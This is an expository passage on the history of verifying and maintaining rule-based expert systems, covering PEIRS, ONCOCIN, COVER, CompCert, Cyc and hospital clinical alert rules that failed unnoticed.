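PEIRS, the successor to GARVAN-ES1, covered a much wider range of laboratory tests at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney. After the developers set up the basic description of the data, a pathologist built the knowledge base without a knowledge engineer, mostly while the program was in routine use. When a report was wrong, the pathologist entered the right interpretation and chose the features that distinguished the patient from the stored case. According to Compton and colleagues, this took about three minutes per rule, and the time hardly rose as the program grew. PEIRS reached about 2,400 rules, was in use for four years, and covered about a quarter of the hospital's chemical pathology. Menzies (1999), in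 *Knowledge maintenance*, gives its coverage as 20% of human biochemistry and its accuracy as 99%.

At three minutes each, 2,400 rules take 120 hours, or three working weeks. Michie's estimate of two rules a week for AL/X is not quite comparable, because it included the time spent finding errors, while the three minutes began after the pathologist had noticed one. Even so, Menzies puts the total maintenance of a 2,000-rule system at a few minutes a day. The gain over GARVAN-ES1 is hard to dismiss, because the subject was similar and some of the same people were involved.

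PEIRS gave one interpretation per case. A later version of the method allows several conclusions per case, so many more stored cases can reach a new rule. The program shows the expert any cases the rule would wrongly apply to, and she adds conditions until there are none. Compton and colleagues found that even when 600 cases might reach a rule, the expert had to look at only two or three.

This is learning from examples, as in the soybean study, except that a person chooses the feature that matters. One case is therefore enough to justify a rule, whereas the soybean program needed hundreds of cases to start. Compton has continued to defend the approach. *Compton publications*, a list of his work, includes a 2021 book with B. H. Kang subtitled *The Alternative to Machine Learning*.

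### What happened to readability

A rule in PEIRS is easy to read in some respects because it is short, its place in the tree shows when it applies, and the case that prompted it is on file. Clancey had to spend hours with the people who wrote MYCIN's rules to learn what the conditions in them were for. With ripple-down rules, a newcomer can compare two stored cases and see which difference the expert thought important, but not why.

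The program as a whole is harder to follow. Nobody ever edits or removes a rule, so Rule 1 still recommends less water for every yellow-leaved plant in wet soil, and a reader learns that this is wrong for a papyrus only by following the exceptions. The knowledge about white crusts is already in two places. To find out everything PEIRS would do with a high calcium level, a reader would have to search its entire tree of 2,400 rules. Researchers have written programs to reconstruct a hierarchy of concepts from such trees, which suggests that readers can't easily see one there.

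GARVAN-ES1 had also become hard to read. Its developers tried to maintain general rules that a doctor could understand on their own, but after three years Rule 22310 was hard to follow. The choice was between a program that became harder to read as people corrected it and one that never offered an overall view but applied each correction only where the expert had added it.

Menzies doubts that reading would have found the faults in any case. He cites an experiment by Glenford Myers in which 59 experienced professionals searched a 63-line program for errors, with no time limit. On average they found five of the 15. He also gives an example one line long, a standard equation for the growth of a population N in an environment that can support C individuals:

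dN/dt = rN(1 - N/C)

The number r is positive in a good environment and negative in a hostile one. If the environment is hostile and overcrowded, r and the bracketed term are both negative, so their product is positive and the equation predicts that the population will grow. Many people have read the equation without noticing this error. It becomes obvious as soon as somebody tries the right case, which is how the pathologist found the faults in PEIRS.

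A system built from ripple-down rules can change its advice even when none of its rules change. One medical system has a condition called "tsh_is_high", but other software decides what counts as high, so a change there would alter the advice. Menzies adds that the method cannot settle disagreements between experts. It also cannot easily express a general procedure. A taxi driver trained this way might learn hundreds of routes between particular streets without ever learning to look at a map.

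The method also depends on someone noticing the errors, because a wrong report that nobody questions never leads to an exception. The users who paid for PEIRS planned for this by making maintenance a permanent item in their budget. They expected an expert to review the program's reports every day and change some of the rules.

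## Checking rules by machine: ONCOCIN, COVER and verified software

The pathologist who maintained PEIRS found its errors one patient at a time. Because rules have a fixed format, another program can also search them for faults before the system is used on any patient. The Stanford group tried this with ONCOCIN, which advised doctors on drug doses for cancer patients in trials of experimental treatments. In *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe describe a checker they wrote while the knowledge base was still growing. The checker, which appeared in 1982, was probably the first of its kind, according to Preece's survey, *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*.

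The checker looked for four kinds of fault:

- **Conflict:** two rules apply in the same situation and reach different conclusions.
- **Redundancy:** two rules apply in the same situation and reach the same conclusion.
- **Subsumption:** two rules reach the same conclusion, but one has extra conditions, so the other applies whenever it does.
- **Missing rule:** a situation calls for a conclusion and no rule supplies one.

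Only a conflict between rules is certain to be an error. ONCOCIN stopped at the first rule that succeeded, so a duplicate rule did no harm unless somebody changed one copy but not the other. In a program with certainty factors, such as MYCIN, a duplicate would count the same evidence twice. Subsumption might be deliberate in such a program, if the expert wanted the more specific rule to add a little weight.

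### An eight-row table

The checker first collected all the rules that set the same quantity in the same context. One such group had seven rules for the dose of Cytoxan in a drug combination called CVP. The rules used three conditions: whether the patient's blood counts were good enough to avoid a reduced dose, whether this was the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it was the first cycle since significant radiation treatment. Three yes-or-no conditions give eight combinations, and the checker listed the rules that applied to each one.

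| Blood counts good enough? | First cycle? | First since radiation? | Rules that apply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 80 | No problem |
| No | Yes | Yes | 67 and 667 | Redundancy |
| Yes | Yes | No | 76 (default) | No problem |
| No | Yes | No | None | Missing rule |
| Yes | No | Yes | 82 | No problem |
| No | No | Yes | 69 and 600 | Conflict |
| Yes | No | No | 76 (default) | No problem |
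| No | No | No | None | Missing rule |

(Rule 76 also fits the other two rows with good blood counts, but ONCOCIN used a default rule only when every ordinary rule had failed.)

The conflict could have harmed a patient. Rule 69 lowers the dose because the patient's blood counts are poor. Rule 600 covers the same patients but omits that reduction, giving them the dose that Rule 82 gives to patients with good counts. Since ONCOCIN stopped at the first rule that succeeded, the dose would have depended on which of the two it tried first.

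Both gaps concern patients with poor blood counts who are not in their first cycle after radiation. A doctor reading the seven rules one by one could easily have missed the gaps. For each gap, the checker could print a draft rule in English, leaving the dose blank for the specialist to fill in.

Suwa and colleagues give no total for the errors they found, but they report that the checker exposed rules the cancer specialist had overlooked. It also exposed conflicts and duplicates, most of which arose because a rule had been given the wrong context. Once it proposed a rule for a combination that made no sense. When the team discussed why, they realised that several yes-or-no quantities were really different values of a single quantity. The specialists and the knowledge engineers also found the tables much easier to interpret than a list of rules, so the checker helped people review the rules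 themselves.

### COVER and the finished systems

ONCOCIN's checker was used on a program that was still being built. COVER, a later tool from Concordia University in Montreal, put the idea to a harder test. In *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, Preece and Shinghal describe running it on five knowledge bases whose developers had already tested them to their own satisfaction and delivered them to users.

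COVER followed chains of rules, so it could detect two conclusions that clashed only after several steps. It also looked for circularity, where a conclusion depends on itself. Preece and Shinghal call anything suspicious an anomaly, because a person still has to decide whether it is an error. Preece, in *Building the Right System Right*, later published these figures for four of the five systems:

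| System and purpose | Size (rules and other objects) | Redundancy | Conflict | Circularity | Deficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMU FDIR, fault diagnosis for NASA | 170 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TAPES, product selection for 3M | 230 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| DISPLAN, care planning for the UK health service | 405 | 5 | 40 | 4 | 17 |
| DMS1, fault diagnosis for Bell Canada | 1,060 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

("Redundancy" includes subsumed rules and rules that can never fire. "Deficiency" mostly means missing rules.)

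Preece labels these as anomalies, but they seem to be only the ones that revealed errors. The table lists no deficiencies for DMS1, although Preece and Shinghal discuss one in that system that turned out to be harmless. The figure of 17 for DISPLAN also matches Menzies's count of real errors among the 59 missing rules that COVER reported. If so, 118 anomalies in four finished systems pointed to real errors. The number of separate mistakes was probably lower, since one bad rule can cause several anomalies.

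The share of false alarms varied widely between systems. All 16 missing rules that COVER reported in TAPES were real errors, compared with 17 of the 59 (29%) in DISPLAN. In many situations without a rule, the program was supposed to do nothing. In DMS1, for example, COVER reported a missing rule for a fuse that had not blown but that the user had replaced anyway. Some circular chains of rules were also intentional. Menzies lists 20 of DISPLAN's 24 circular chains as errors, but Preece's figure of 4 fits better with Preece and Shinghal's remark that circularity was one of the least useful warnings.

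One of the real errors was a rule in the NASA system that never fired, because it required a control called "aah" to be off and the gyro to be on, a combination that could not occur. Its author had meant "aah on". A careful reader could have caught the mistake, because the rule would have printed that the aah had failed to correct a roll, which implies that the aah was on. COVER caught it only because someone had specified that the two settings were incompatible.

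DISPLAN, which planned patients' discharge from hospital, had a conflict that was much harder to see. For a homeless patient, one rule set "going home" to "no" and another marked every category of home assessment as irrelevant. Both rules were sensible, but "going home" was one of those categories, so the program could give it two values at once. To spot the conflict, a reader would have to know what was on a list stored outside the two rules, much as XCON's maintainers had to know what other rules did with the facts in a shared store.

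COVER therefore found errors that both testing and reading had missed. Preece cites a survey in which developers of business systems used reading, or inspection, more than any other technique, though he considers it arguably the least reliable. He also describes an experiment at the company SAIC, where a successor to COVER significantly helped both developers and subject experts find faults planted in two systems for the nuclear power industry.

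### A billion situations

The Cytoxan table was small because it had only three conditions. Each additional yes-or-no condition doubles the number of rows. Ten conditions give 1,024 rows, and 30 give 1,073,741,824. A doctor who checked one row every second, day and night, would need 34 years to check the larger table.

Computers are faster, and builders rarely need the whole table. ONCOCIN's checker kept its tables small by taking one quantity and one context at a time. KB-Reducer, a checker from AT&T, worked out which combinations of facts would lead to each conclusion. In the worst case, it had to allow for each fact being true, false or irrelevant, which gives 3²⁵, or about 847 billion, combinations for 25 facts. Its developer, Allen Ginsberg, pointed out that this could happen only if somebody had written rules distinguishing all those cases. According to Preece's survey, KB-Reducer generated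 35,000 combinations for a knowledge base of 570 rules and took ten hours, which was acceptable for a job that could run overnight.

Missing rules are harder to find, because a gap can be anywhere. A checker that tries every combination of facts will propose rules for pregnant men and alcoholic infants, examples that Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe give in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, a later version of their paper. COVER avoided most of these absurd combinations by combining only facts that the existing rules already connected, but it could therefore miss a gap involving two facts that nobody had thought to relate. Preece considered this a basic limitation of all such tools, since they examine only the text of the rules and have "no access to semantic knowledge about the real world".

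### Two rules that pass every check

Consider a program that gives advice about aspirin with two rules:

1. If the patient has a fever, then give aspirin.
2. If the patient does not have a fever, then do not give aspirin.

There is one condition, so the table has two rows. Exactly one rule applies in each row, so there is no conflict, redundancy, subsumption or missing rule. The rules are also not circular. But following the first rule may kill a child who has influenza, because aspirin given to children with influenza or chickenpox is associated with Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that damages the liver and makes the brain swell.

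The checker reports no problem, because age is not in the table. If somebody adds age as a condition of the first rule, the table grows to four rows and the checker reports that no rule covers feverish children. That is useful, but it requires a person to realise first that age matters. A paediatrician reading these rules in 1970 would probably have approved them too. Doctors routinely gave aspirin to feverish children until studies around 1980 linked it to Reye's syndrome, by comparing children who had developed the syndrome with similar children who had not.

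A consistency check does not test whether rules are medically correct, so the program would still pass if someone swapped its two conclusions. Like the automatic checks in PROSE, a consistency check would also miss a wrong number, such as 2,500 milligrams instead of 250 in ONCOCIN's Rule 80.

An experiment with planted faults confirms this blind spot. In *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems*, Preece, Talbot and Vignollet used a 207-rule program that monitored satellite batteries for the European Space Agency. Experienced developers independently planted about 25 plausible faults in each of three copies. The researchers then applied a consistency checker, a simple completeness checker and a test-case generator. Together, the three tools found more than 61% of the faults in each copy. Alone, the consistency checker found at least 35%, the test-case generator at least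 31% and the completeness checker at least 27%.

The methods complemented one another. Without the consistency checker, for example, 12% of the faults would have gone undetected. The two checkers could not detect wrong numbers at all, and the testing tool performed poorly on them because it did not test values close to the rules' thresholds. The figures probably overstate the tools' performance somewhat, because the researchers used the original program to decide which warnings were genuine, and developers building a new system have no correct copy to consult.

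### Software proved against a specification

To show that a program is correct and not merely consistent, people need a specification, which states what the program should do. Some software has a specification exact enough for a mathematical proof, and a computer can check every step of that proof. Unlike a set of test cases, the proof covers every input the specification allows.

A well-known example is CompCert, a compiler that translates programs from the language C into instructions for a processor. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues in France defined mathematically what C programs mean and what the processor's instructions do, then proved that most of CompCert's translation preserves the meaning of the original program.

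Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr tested CompCert alongside ordinary compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, and compared how different compilers handled them. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

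CompCert was on that list too, but its wrong-code bugs were outside the proof. Some were in the front end, which reads the C text and which Leroy's team had not verified at the time. Others involved an instruction with a number too large for the space the processor allows. The mathematical description of the processor omitted this limit because a later program, the assembler, was expected to catch such numbers, and it did. Yang and colleagues found no bugs in the middle of CompCert, where the other compilers had many. By early 2011, they could not find a wrong-code error in its development version, even after about six years of processor time.

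Fonseca, Zhang, Wang and Krishnamurthy (2017) found a similar pattern in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. A distributed system runs on several computers that have to stay in agreement even when messages are lost and machines fail. The researchers examined three systems whose builders had proved them correct, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the proved part to the operating system and the network, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. Some of these bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results. The researchers found no bugs in the protocols, which the proofs had covered. These are the procedures for keeping the computers in agreement, and they are notoriously hard to get right.

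These results are good evidence that proof makes software more reliable. Readability contributed little, since few people could find a subtle translation error by reading a compiler. Most of the remaining errors occurred where the proof relied on an assumption about something outside it, such as the size of a number or the behaviour of a network.

### Smith and the rising moon

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, argued in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) that no proof can remove assumptions of this kind altogether. He began with an incident on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland reported a massive Soviet missile attack. The radar had picked up the moon rising over the horizon, which the people who specified the system's response had not thought of.

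Smith explained that every program is built on a model of the world, which includes some objects and properties and ignores everything else. The builders write both the specification and the program in terms of that model, and a proof of correctness shows that these two descriptions agree. But the program acts in the actual world, which includes everything the model left out, and no proof covers the relation between the model and the world. Smith therefore thought "correctness" a misleading name for the consistency of two descriptions.

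A proof that a program meets its specification may be of little use if the specification is wrong. For the aspirin program, someone could write the specification "give aspirin to every patient with a fever and to nobody else" and prove that the two rules satisfy it. The proof would be valid, but following the program's advice would be just as dangerous for the child.

Smith's point applies to every program, so it alone does not explain why CompCert did so well. The difference is that a model of a compiler has to leave out much less than a model of a patient. The C language is a human invention with a written standard, and a compiler translates one formal text into another. The few parts of the world that matter, such as the processor, are also built to a design. A model of a patient leaves out nearly everything about her, and doctors may not know which omissions matter. It can also become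 outdated while the rules stay the same, as has happened with hospital alert rules.

### What a medical specification would have to contain

One possible specification for MYCIN is that it should recommend the treatment that gives the patient the best chance of recovery. To prove that MYCIN met it, the builders would have needed a mathematical account of how each infection responds to each drug in each kind of patient, which medicine did not have. Another is that MYCIN should agree with specialists, but the eight judges in its blinded test often disagreed with one another. A third is a complete list of the right treatment for every combination of findings, but that list would be another knowledge base, which somebody would also have to check against real patients.

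Preece thought this difficulty was inherent in expert systems. People chose them for problems they could not define well enough to solve with a conventional program, so the requirements were ill-defined as well. Most of the successful attempts to prove properties of rule-based programs had been on toy problems, such as tic-tac-toe and packing groceries, although IBM had verified one system of industrial size.

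Part of the job can still be specified exactly. Preece adopts a distinction from John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI, between minimum requirements, which often state what a program must never do, and desired requirements, which concern how good its answers are. For a program that plans how to load vehicles, a minimum requirement is that it never produces a dangerously unbalanced load. A desired requirement might be that 90% of its plans come within 15% of the best possible plan, which may be hard to determine. For MYCIN, a minimum requirement could have been never to recommend a drug to which the patient had a recorded allergy. Explicit rules suit proofs that a program meets such a requirement. This guarantee would be valuable, although it would not cover an allergy that nobody had entered.

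ONCOCIN came closer than MYCIN to having a full specification, because each trial had a written protocol that specified the doses and when to change them. According to Preece and colleagues, researchers later built a reference model of what ONCOCIN should do and tested the program against it. But the protocols were plans for experiments, and they kept patients' treatment uniform so that doctors could compare the results of different therapies. A program that followed a protocol perfectly could still be giving some patients the worse treatment.

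## Cyc: the attempt to cure brittleness with common sense

Smith argued that every program works from a model that leaves out most of the world. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist who had taught at Stanford, thought expert systems broke down because their models left out too much, and he set out to write down the missing knowledge. He began the Cyc project in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and a new company, Cycorp, took it over about ten years later. B. J. Copeland's *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering* (1997) calls Cyc the most severe test to date of the idea that a program's knowledge can consist of explicit statements.

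### The car with measles

One of Lenat's examples was a program that diagnoses skin diseases. If someone describes a rusty car and mentions its reddish spots, the program diagnoses measles. Its rules about spots may be sound, but none requires the patient to be alive, because no doctor would think to write that down. As with MYCIN and McCarthy's cholera patient, nothing in the program marks the case as unsuitable.

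In their 1985 paper, Lenat and colleagues work through a less obvious case. An expert enters the rule that if a doctor asks a patient "Do you have X?" and the patient answers yes, then the patient has X. The rule works well for a while and then produces some wrong diagnoses, because patients lie about certain things. The expert can add a list of those things, such as illegal drug use, but will probably forget some, and the list will need to change as society does.

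Lenat and colleagues blame a "knowledge illusion". The rule makes sense to readers because they already know what doctors, patients and interviews are. In the program, the interview is only an operation that returns yes, no or unknown. The program would run the rule in the same way if it were written "If the result of F083(A,B,C) was D, then conclude F002(B,C)". A specialist who approves such a rule is therefore relying on knowledge that the program doesn't have.

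Cyc was meant to make expert systems less brittle by connecting the terms in their rules to a large store of general knowledge. In one example, an expert tells Cyc that a doctor's interview question is a kind of query. A query is a kind of communication, and it also depends on memory. Cyc already has conditions for both: the listener has to understand the message, the speaker has to want to convey it, and the memory has to be accurate. Cyc negates each condition to list the ways a rule that relies on the patient's answer could fail. The patient may have misunderstood the question, misremembered the answer or preferred not to tell the truth, or the doctor may have misunderstood the reply.

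Nobody had to think of these exceptions while writing the medical rule, and the same general knowledge would also apply to a rule about questioning a witness. It could also help to discard unlikely exceptions. For example, the doctor probably didn't ask a misleading question on purpose, because doctors provide a service to patients. Lenat and colleagues acknowledged that the list of exceptions would never be complete, since a more detailed description of a conversation always reveals more ways for it to go wrong.

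### From an encyclopaedia to its white space

The team planned to get this general knowledge from a one-volume encyclopaedia. They would represent about 400 articles, one of each type, and write down everything each author had assumed the reader knew. McCarthy suggested two sentences that show how much that could be: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." To follow them, a reader has to know that Wellington was still alive and had heard the news. This depends on knowing that news of famous people spreads and that someone would have wanted to tell him.

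After that, 10 to 50 less specialised staff would add the other 30,000 or so articles, mostly by copying and editing existing entries. At one paragraph per person per day, this would take about 150 person-years, and the whole project would take roughly a decade. In 1985 each new article still required dozens of new common-sense entries, but the team expected this to fall eventually to one entry for every ten articles.

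The project later shifted its focus from the articles themselves to what their writers had left unsaid, which Lenat called the white space. Lenat's *CYC: A Large-Scale Investment in Knowledge Infrastructure* (1995) gives examples: people have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. By then the project had taken about 100 person-years and had about a million hand-written assertions, the builders' term for Cyc's facts and rules.

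Lenat had intended the first million assertions to give Cyc enough knowledge to learn from ordinary text, and in 1995 he had very high hopes that it would do so over the next ten years. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) put the knowledge base at tens of millions of assertions and the effort at 2,000 person-years. Software had made the work faster, but staff still checked every assertion by hand before entering it.

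That is about 13 times the estimate of 150 person-years, although the comparison is a little unfair because the original figure covered only entering an encyclopaedia, and Cyc became a much larger project. The number of assertions is a poor measure of progress, because one good generalisation can replace many specific statements. For example, separate rules recording that a moose is not a mouse, and likewise for every other pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, would number on the order of 100 million. Cyc's builders instead used the biologists' classification and a single rule: if neither of two groups includes the other, assume that they have no members in common.

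Lenat repeatedly predicted that Cyc would soon begin to learn by itself, but it never did. In 2001 he expected it to have 100 million assertions by 2007, about as many as he thought a typical person knows. Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), which reconstructs the project's history from archives, puts its size at about 30 million assertions and its cost at $200 million, and concludes that it failed.

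### Contexts, arguments and 1,100 reasoners

The builders first put all their assertions into one common pool, but they soon ran into contradictions. For example, people can usually see one another's noses but not their hearts, yet a heart is visible during heart surgery, and nobody can see a nose in total darkness. The builders therefore had Cyc store each assertion in one or more contexts, called microtheories. Each microtheory has its own assumptions, such as that there is enough light and that everyone involved is awake and healthy.

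Two microtheories, or contexts, may contradict each other. Cyc can name some Jedi in the context of *Star Wars* and answer that there are none in the context of the real world. When it uses an assertion from one context in another, it has to bring along any assumptions that the two do not share. Lenat compared the arrangement to a suit of armour, made of small rigid plates with a limited number of joints. By 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts.

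Contradictions also occur within a context, because almost every assertion is true only by default. Each assertion originally had a certainty factor, as in MYCIN, but the builders largely abandoned these numbers because they became unmanageable. Dozens of people were making up values for hundreds of thousands of rules, and somebody could make one rule override another by changing the fourth decimal place. Cyc instead collects arguments for and against each possible answer and uses further rules to choose among them. Suppose Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but in Lenat and Marcus's example most residents of Vitoria speak Basque. Cyc chooses the second argument because it is more specific, much as XCON's engine chose the more specific of two rules.

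Speed was another problem. The builders wanted a language that could express almost anything people say, including what one government wants another to believe, but a general program for reasoning in such a language is extremely slow. Cyc therefore also has specialised reasoning modules, about 20 in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023, each of which works quickly on one type of problem. One solves quadratic equations. Another works out in advance everything that follows from chains of "is located in", so Cyc can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way instead of going through dozens of steps.

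Cyc runs the fastest module that can make progress on a problem, and repeats this until it has an answer or runs out of time. As a result, it may fail to draw a conclusion that follows from its own assertions. Lenat wrote in 1995 that the project had given up completeness of inference for expressiveness and efficiency.

### What outsiders could find out

Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, visited the project in 1994 with a list of questions. *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, a mailing-list message from about 2001, summarises his report on the visit. According to the message, Pratt and his hosts barely started on the list, and Cyc seemed to cover less than a third of what Lenat's optimistic accounts had led him to expect. The knowledge base had roughly tripled by the time of the message, but the writer doubted that this would have made much difference to what Pratt saw.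 This is a second-hand impression of one visit, early in a project that lasted decades.

Later outside evidence is scarce. In 2015 Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, and Gary Marcus wrote that "no systematic evaluation of the contents, capacities, and limitations of CYC has been published". Some organisations had tested Cyc privately and kept the results to themselves. Davis and Marcus were sympathetic to symbolic AI, and Marcus defended Cyc with Lenat eight years later, but they complained that outsiders could not tell how well it worked.

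The journalist Clive Thompson wrote in 2001 that Cyc had once inferred that a bronze statue would still be a statue after somebody melted it. Its builders had entered the fact that bronze remains bronze whether it is solid or liquid, but not that a statue has to keep its shape, so Cyc applied the fact about the material to the object. The assertion about bronze was true, and a reader checking it would have had no reason to object. The error was another case of brittleness, caused by a gap in the kind of knowledge that Cyc was supposed to supply. One early mistake does not show how often Cyc made such errors, and there seems to be no published error rate.

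Organisations did pay for Cyc. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. Doctors would type requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a heart operation), and the system would explain why it had selected each patient. In a 2019 talk, Lenat said that the clinic work had required 120,000 new assertions, and that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's questions were already in the system.

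If that is right, Cyc was constantly using its general knowledge. That knowledge may not have improved the answers, since a smaller program written for the clinic might have answered just as well. Lenat and colleagues had described the appropriate test in 1985, which was to connect other programs to Cyc and measure how much they improved. Liu found no evidence that Cyc's common sense gave it an advantage over competitors. In his account, all its known commercial uses relied on standard methods for expert systems, database integration and information retrieval. He also quotes former employees who suspected that much of what customers saw came from solutions programmed for each project, but these are anonymous comments from an internet forum and therefore weak evidence.

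Liu's verdict has not ended the ambition. Also in 2025, Chaudhri, Baru and 30 co-authors wrote in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* that the goal of a comprehensive, general-purpose knowledge resource like Cyc persists.

### What a chain of reasoning can guarantee

Lenat and Marcus defend Cyc mainly by arguing that people can inspect its reasoning. For every argument, Cyc produces a complete record of the steps, with the origin of each fact and rule, and can print it in somewhat stilted English. They contrast this with the chatbots of early 2023. When a doctor asked ChatGPT for a source, it gave a convincing reference to an article that did not exist, with the names of a real journal and real researchers. Cycorp used the same argument to sell the program. *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) says that machine learning "can't explain its results".

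Their best example is a project with the Cleveland Clinic on genetic data. Databases of patients' genomes contained many correlations between mutations and diseases, most of them probably meaningless. Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain each correlation. In one case, the chain went from a mutation to a nearby gene, then to a protein and a chemical reaction, and about ten steps later to early osteoporosis. The chain also implied that the patient would have slightly raised vitamin D, a prediction that researchers could check in the records and could not have drawn from the correlation alone. Lenat and Marcus do not report how many of the predictions were true.

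A chain like this makes a conclusion traceable, but it is weaker evidence that the conclusion is right. Lenat and Marcus warn that long chains of logic can lead to error when each step is only usually true, and they say Cyc often produces hundred-step arguments. If every step were 99% reliable and the errors were independent, all hundred would hold only about 37% of the time. Real chains should do better because many of their steps are definitions or arithmetic, but a reader who finds every step plausible could still easily accept a false conclusion.

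Predicting Cyc's behaviour is much harder than checking one of its answers. Lenat and Marcus estimate that a single step of reasoning from the whole knowledge base could produce tens of billions of new conclusions, and a few more steps could produce trillions of trillions. Nobody can review these in advance. A useful tool warned the builders when a new assertion appeared to contradict an existing one, but the statement about bronze did not contradict anything.

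The effect of an assertion also depends on its context, or microtheory, and choosing the right one took skill. Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran, who studied a version of Cyc released to researchers, reported in 2010 that finding the right microtheory could easily take a trained specialist several minutes. Some microtheories were 50 levels down in the hierarchy. Someone who puts a correct assertion in the wrong microtheory may not notice until Cyc gives a wrong answer or no answer.

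When Cyc fails to answer a question, the reason is particularly hard to determine. The knowledge may be absent or in another context, or Cyc may have run out of time before it could combine the relevant assertions. In each case, there is no finished argument to read. Cyc might also answer the same question if given more time or another reasoning module, even if every assertion stays the same.

Lenat supplied the best evidence of how little Cyc's builders could foresee about its behavior. As a last resort, Cyc had a general theorem prover, a slow program that could in principle work on any problem. In a footnote to the 2023 paper, he recalls the team noticing that more than a million queries in a row had called on the prover and run out of time. Looking further back, they found that this had been happening for decades. They switched it off about ten years before the paper appeared, and the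 only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. The people who had written the system could have read its code all along, but they learned of the prover's failure much later, from a record of queries.

Lenat and Marcus acknowledged that Cyc's knowledge was often not broad or deep enough, that it was often too slow, and that it understood English less well than the chatbots did. They recommended combining Cyc with the chatbots so that each could check the other. They also thought that a trustworthy AI should have an accurate idea of what it does and does not know. McCarthy had found this lacking in the expert systems of the 1980s, and testing Cyc for it would be the most direct way to see whether Cyc had cured their brittleness. The paper explains Cyc's design but gives no test results on this or any other point.

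Cyc's assertions are readable in principle, but most people no longer have access to them. Cycorp stopped distributing OpenCyc, a free version with part of the knowledge base, in 2017, and the version for researchers was no longer available by about 2019. The full knowledge base was never public. Cycorp's staff can trace Cyc's reasoning through every assertion, and customers can read the explanation that comes with an answer, but outsiders who want to know what Cyc would get wrong have neither the rules nor a published set of results to examine.

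## Hospital alert rules that stopped working unnoticed

Rules that hospitals rely on every day have failed for years without anybody noticing, just as Cyc's theorem prover failed for decades before its builders noticed the pattern in a record of queries. These rules, called clinical decision support, are part of the electronic health record, the software that holds patients' notes, prescriptions and test results. They remind a doctor to order a test or warn that a drug may be dangerous.

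Hospital alert rules look much like the expert-system rules of the 1980s, and hospitals are still writing new ones. *Knowledge-based clinical decision support system for the automated classification of anemia* (2025) describes a program for dialysis patients that its builders explicitly designed as an if-then expert system. A large hospital group can have more rules than XCON did. *A study of diverse clinical decision support rule authoring environments* (2012) reports over 7,000 at Partners HealthCare, the Boston group that includes Brigham and Women's Hospital.

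MYCIN's users had to answer a long list of questions. An alert rule usually takes its facts from the patient's record instead, which saves doctors that work but makes the rule depend on how other people and programs store those facts.

### The amiodarone alert

Amiodarone steadies an irregular heartbeat, but it often disturbs the thyroid. Brigham and Women's therefore wanted patients on the drug to have a yearly test of TSH, one of the hormones that GARVAN-ES1 interpreted. In simplified English, its rule was:

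- If the patient has been taking amiodarone for at least a year, and
- the patient has had no TSH test in the past year,
- then suggest a TSH test.

In February 2013 Adam Wright, a researcher at the hospital, was demonstrating the record system for a comparison of vendors' products. He opened the records of several test patients who had taken the drug for over a year without a TSH test, and no alert appeared.

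*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) traces the failure to a changed drug code. The system stored each drug as a number, and in November 2009 the number for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099. Nobody updated the alert rule, which kept checking for 40.

The fault was hard to see because it took effect slowly. Patients who were already taking amiodarone kept the old number in their records, so the alert still worked for them. The new number applied only to patients who started the drug after the change, and they were not due for a reminder until they had taken it for a year. The change therefore had no visible effect before November 2010. After that, the number of alerts gradually fell as existing patients stopped taking the drug and new ones started.

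The fault lasted more than three years. The researchers estimated from the alert's record before and after the fault that the alert should have fired 33,293 times in that period. It fired 23,519 times, so about 9,774 alerts (29%) were missing. The same patient can set off an alert repeatedly, so the number of patients who missed a reminder was smaller. The study does not report whether any of them came to harm.

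A thyroid specialist who read the rule in 2013 would have approved it, because neither its text nor the medicine behind it had changed. The specialist would have read "amiodarone" as the name of a drug, but the program treated it as the number 40. This is the "knowledge illusion" that Lenat and colleagues described. Someone who saw the 40 would still have had to look it up in the drug dictionary, which a different group maintained. A consistency check like ONCOCIN's would also have passed the rule, because it did not conflict with any other. The explanation facilities of the 1970s would not have helped much either, because a doctor has no reason to ask about an alert that has not appeared.

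### Three more faults at the same hospital

Wright's team then graphed how often each of the system's 201 active alerts had fired. Massachusetts law requires regular lead tests for young children, and the alert reminding doctors to order one for two-year-olds stood out immediately. It had slowed abruptly in 2009, stopped, and started again in 2011. The alerts for children aged one, three and four had worked throughout.

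The log in which staff were supposed to record every edit listed no change to this rule since 2006. An automatic log had recorded edits, but a software fault made it impossible to reconstruct them. The team had old backup tapes restored and found that somebody had added two conditions to the rule, about the child's sex and whether the child smoked. Neither condition specified what answer to look for, and the program treated such conditions as false, so the rule could never fire. Wright and colleagues suspect that an engineer had meant to edit a different rule. They estimate that 176,708 alerts were missing over 850 days.

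Anyone who read the rule would have noticed this fault, because it checked a two-year-old's smoking status. But nobody had a reason to read it, and whoever later removed the two conditions left no note either.

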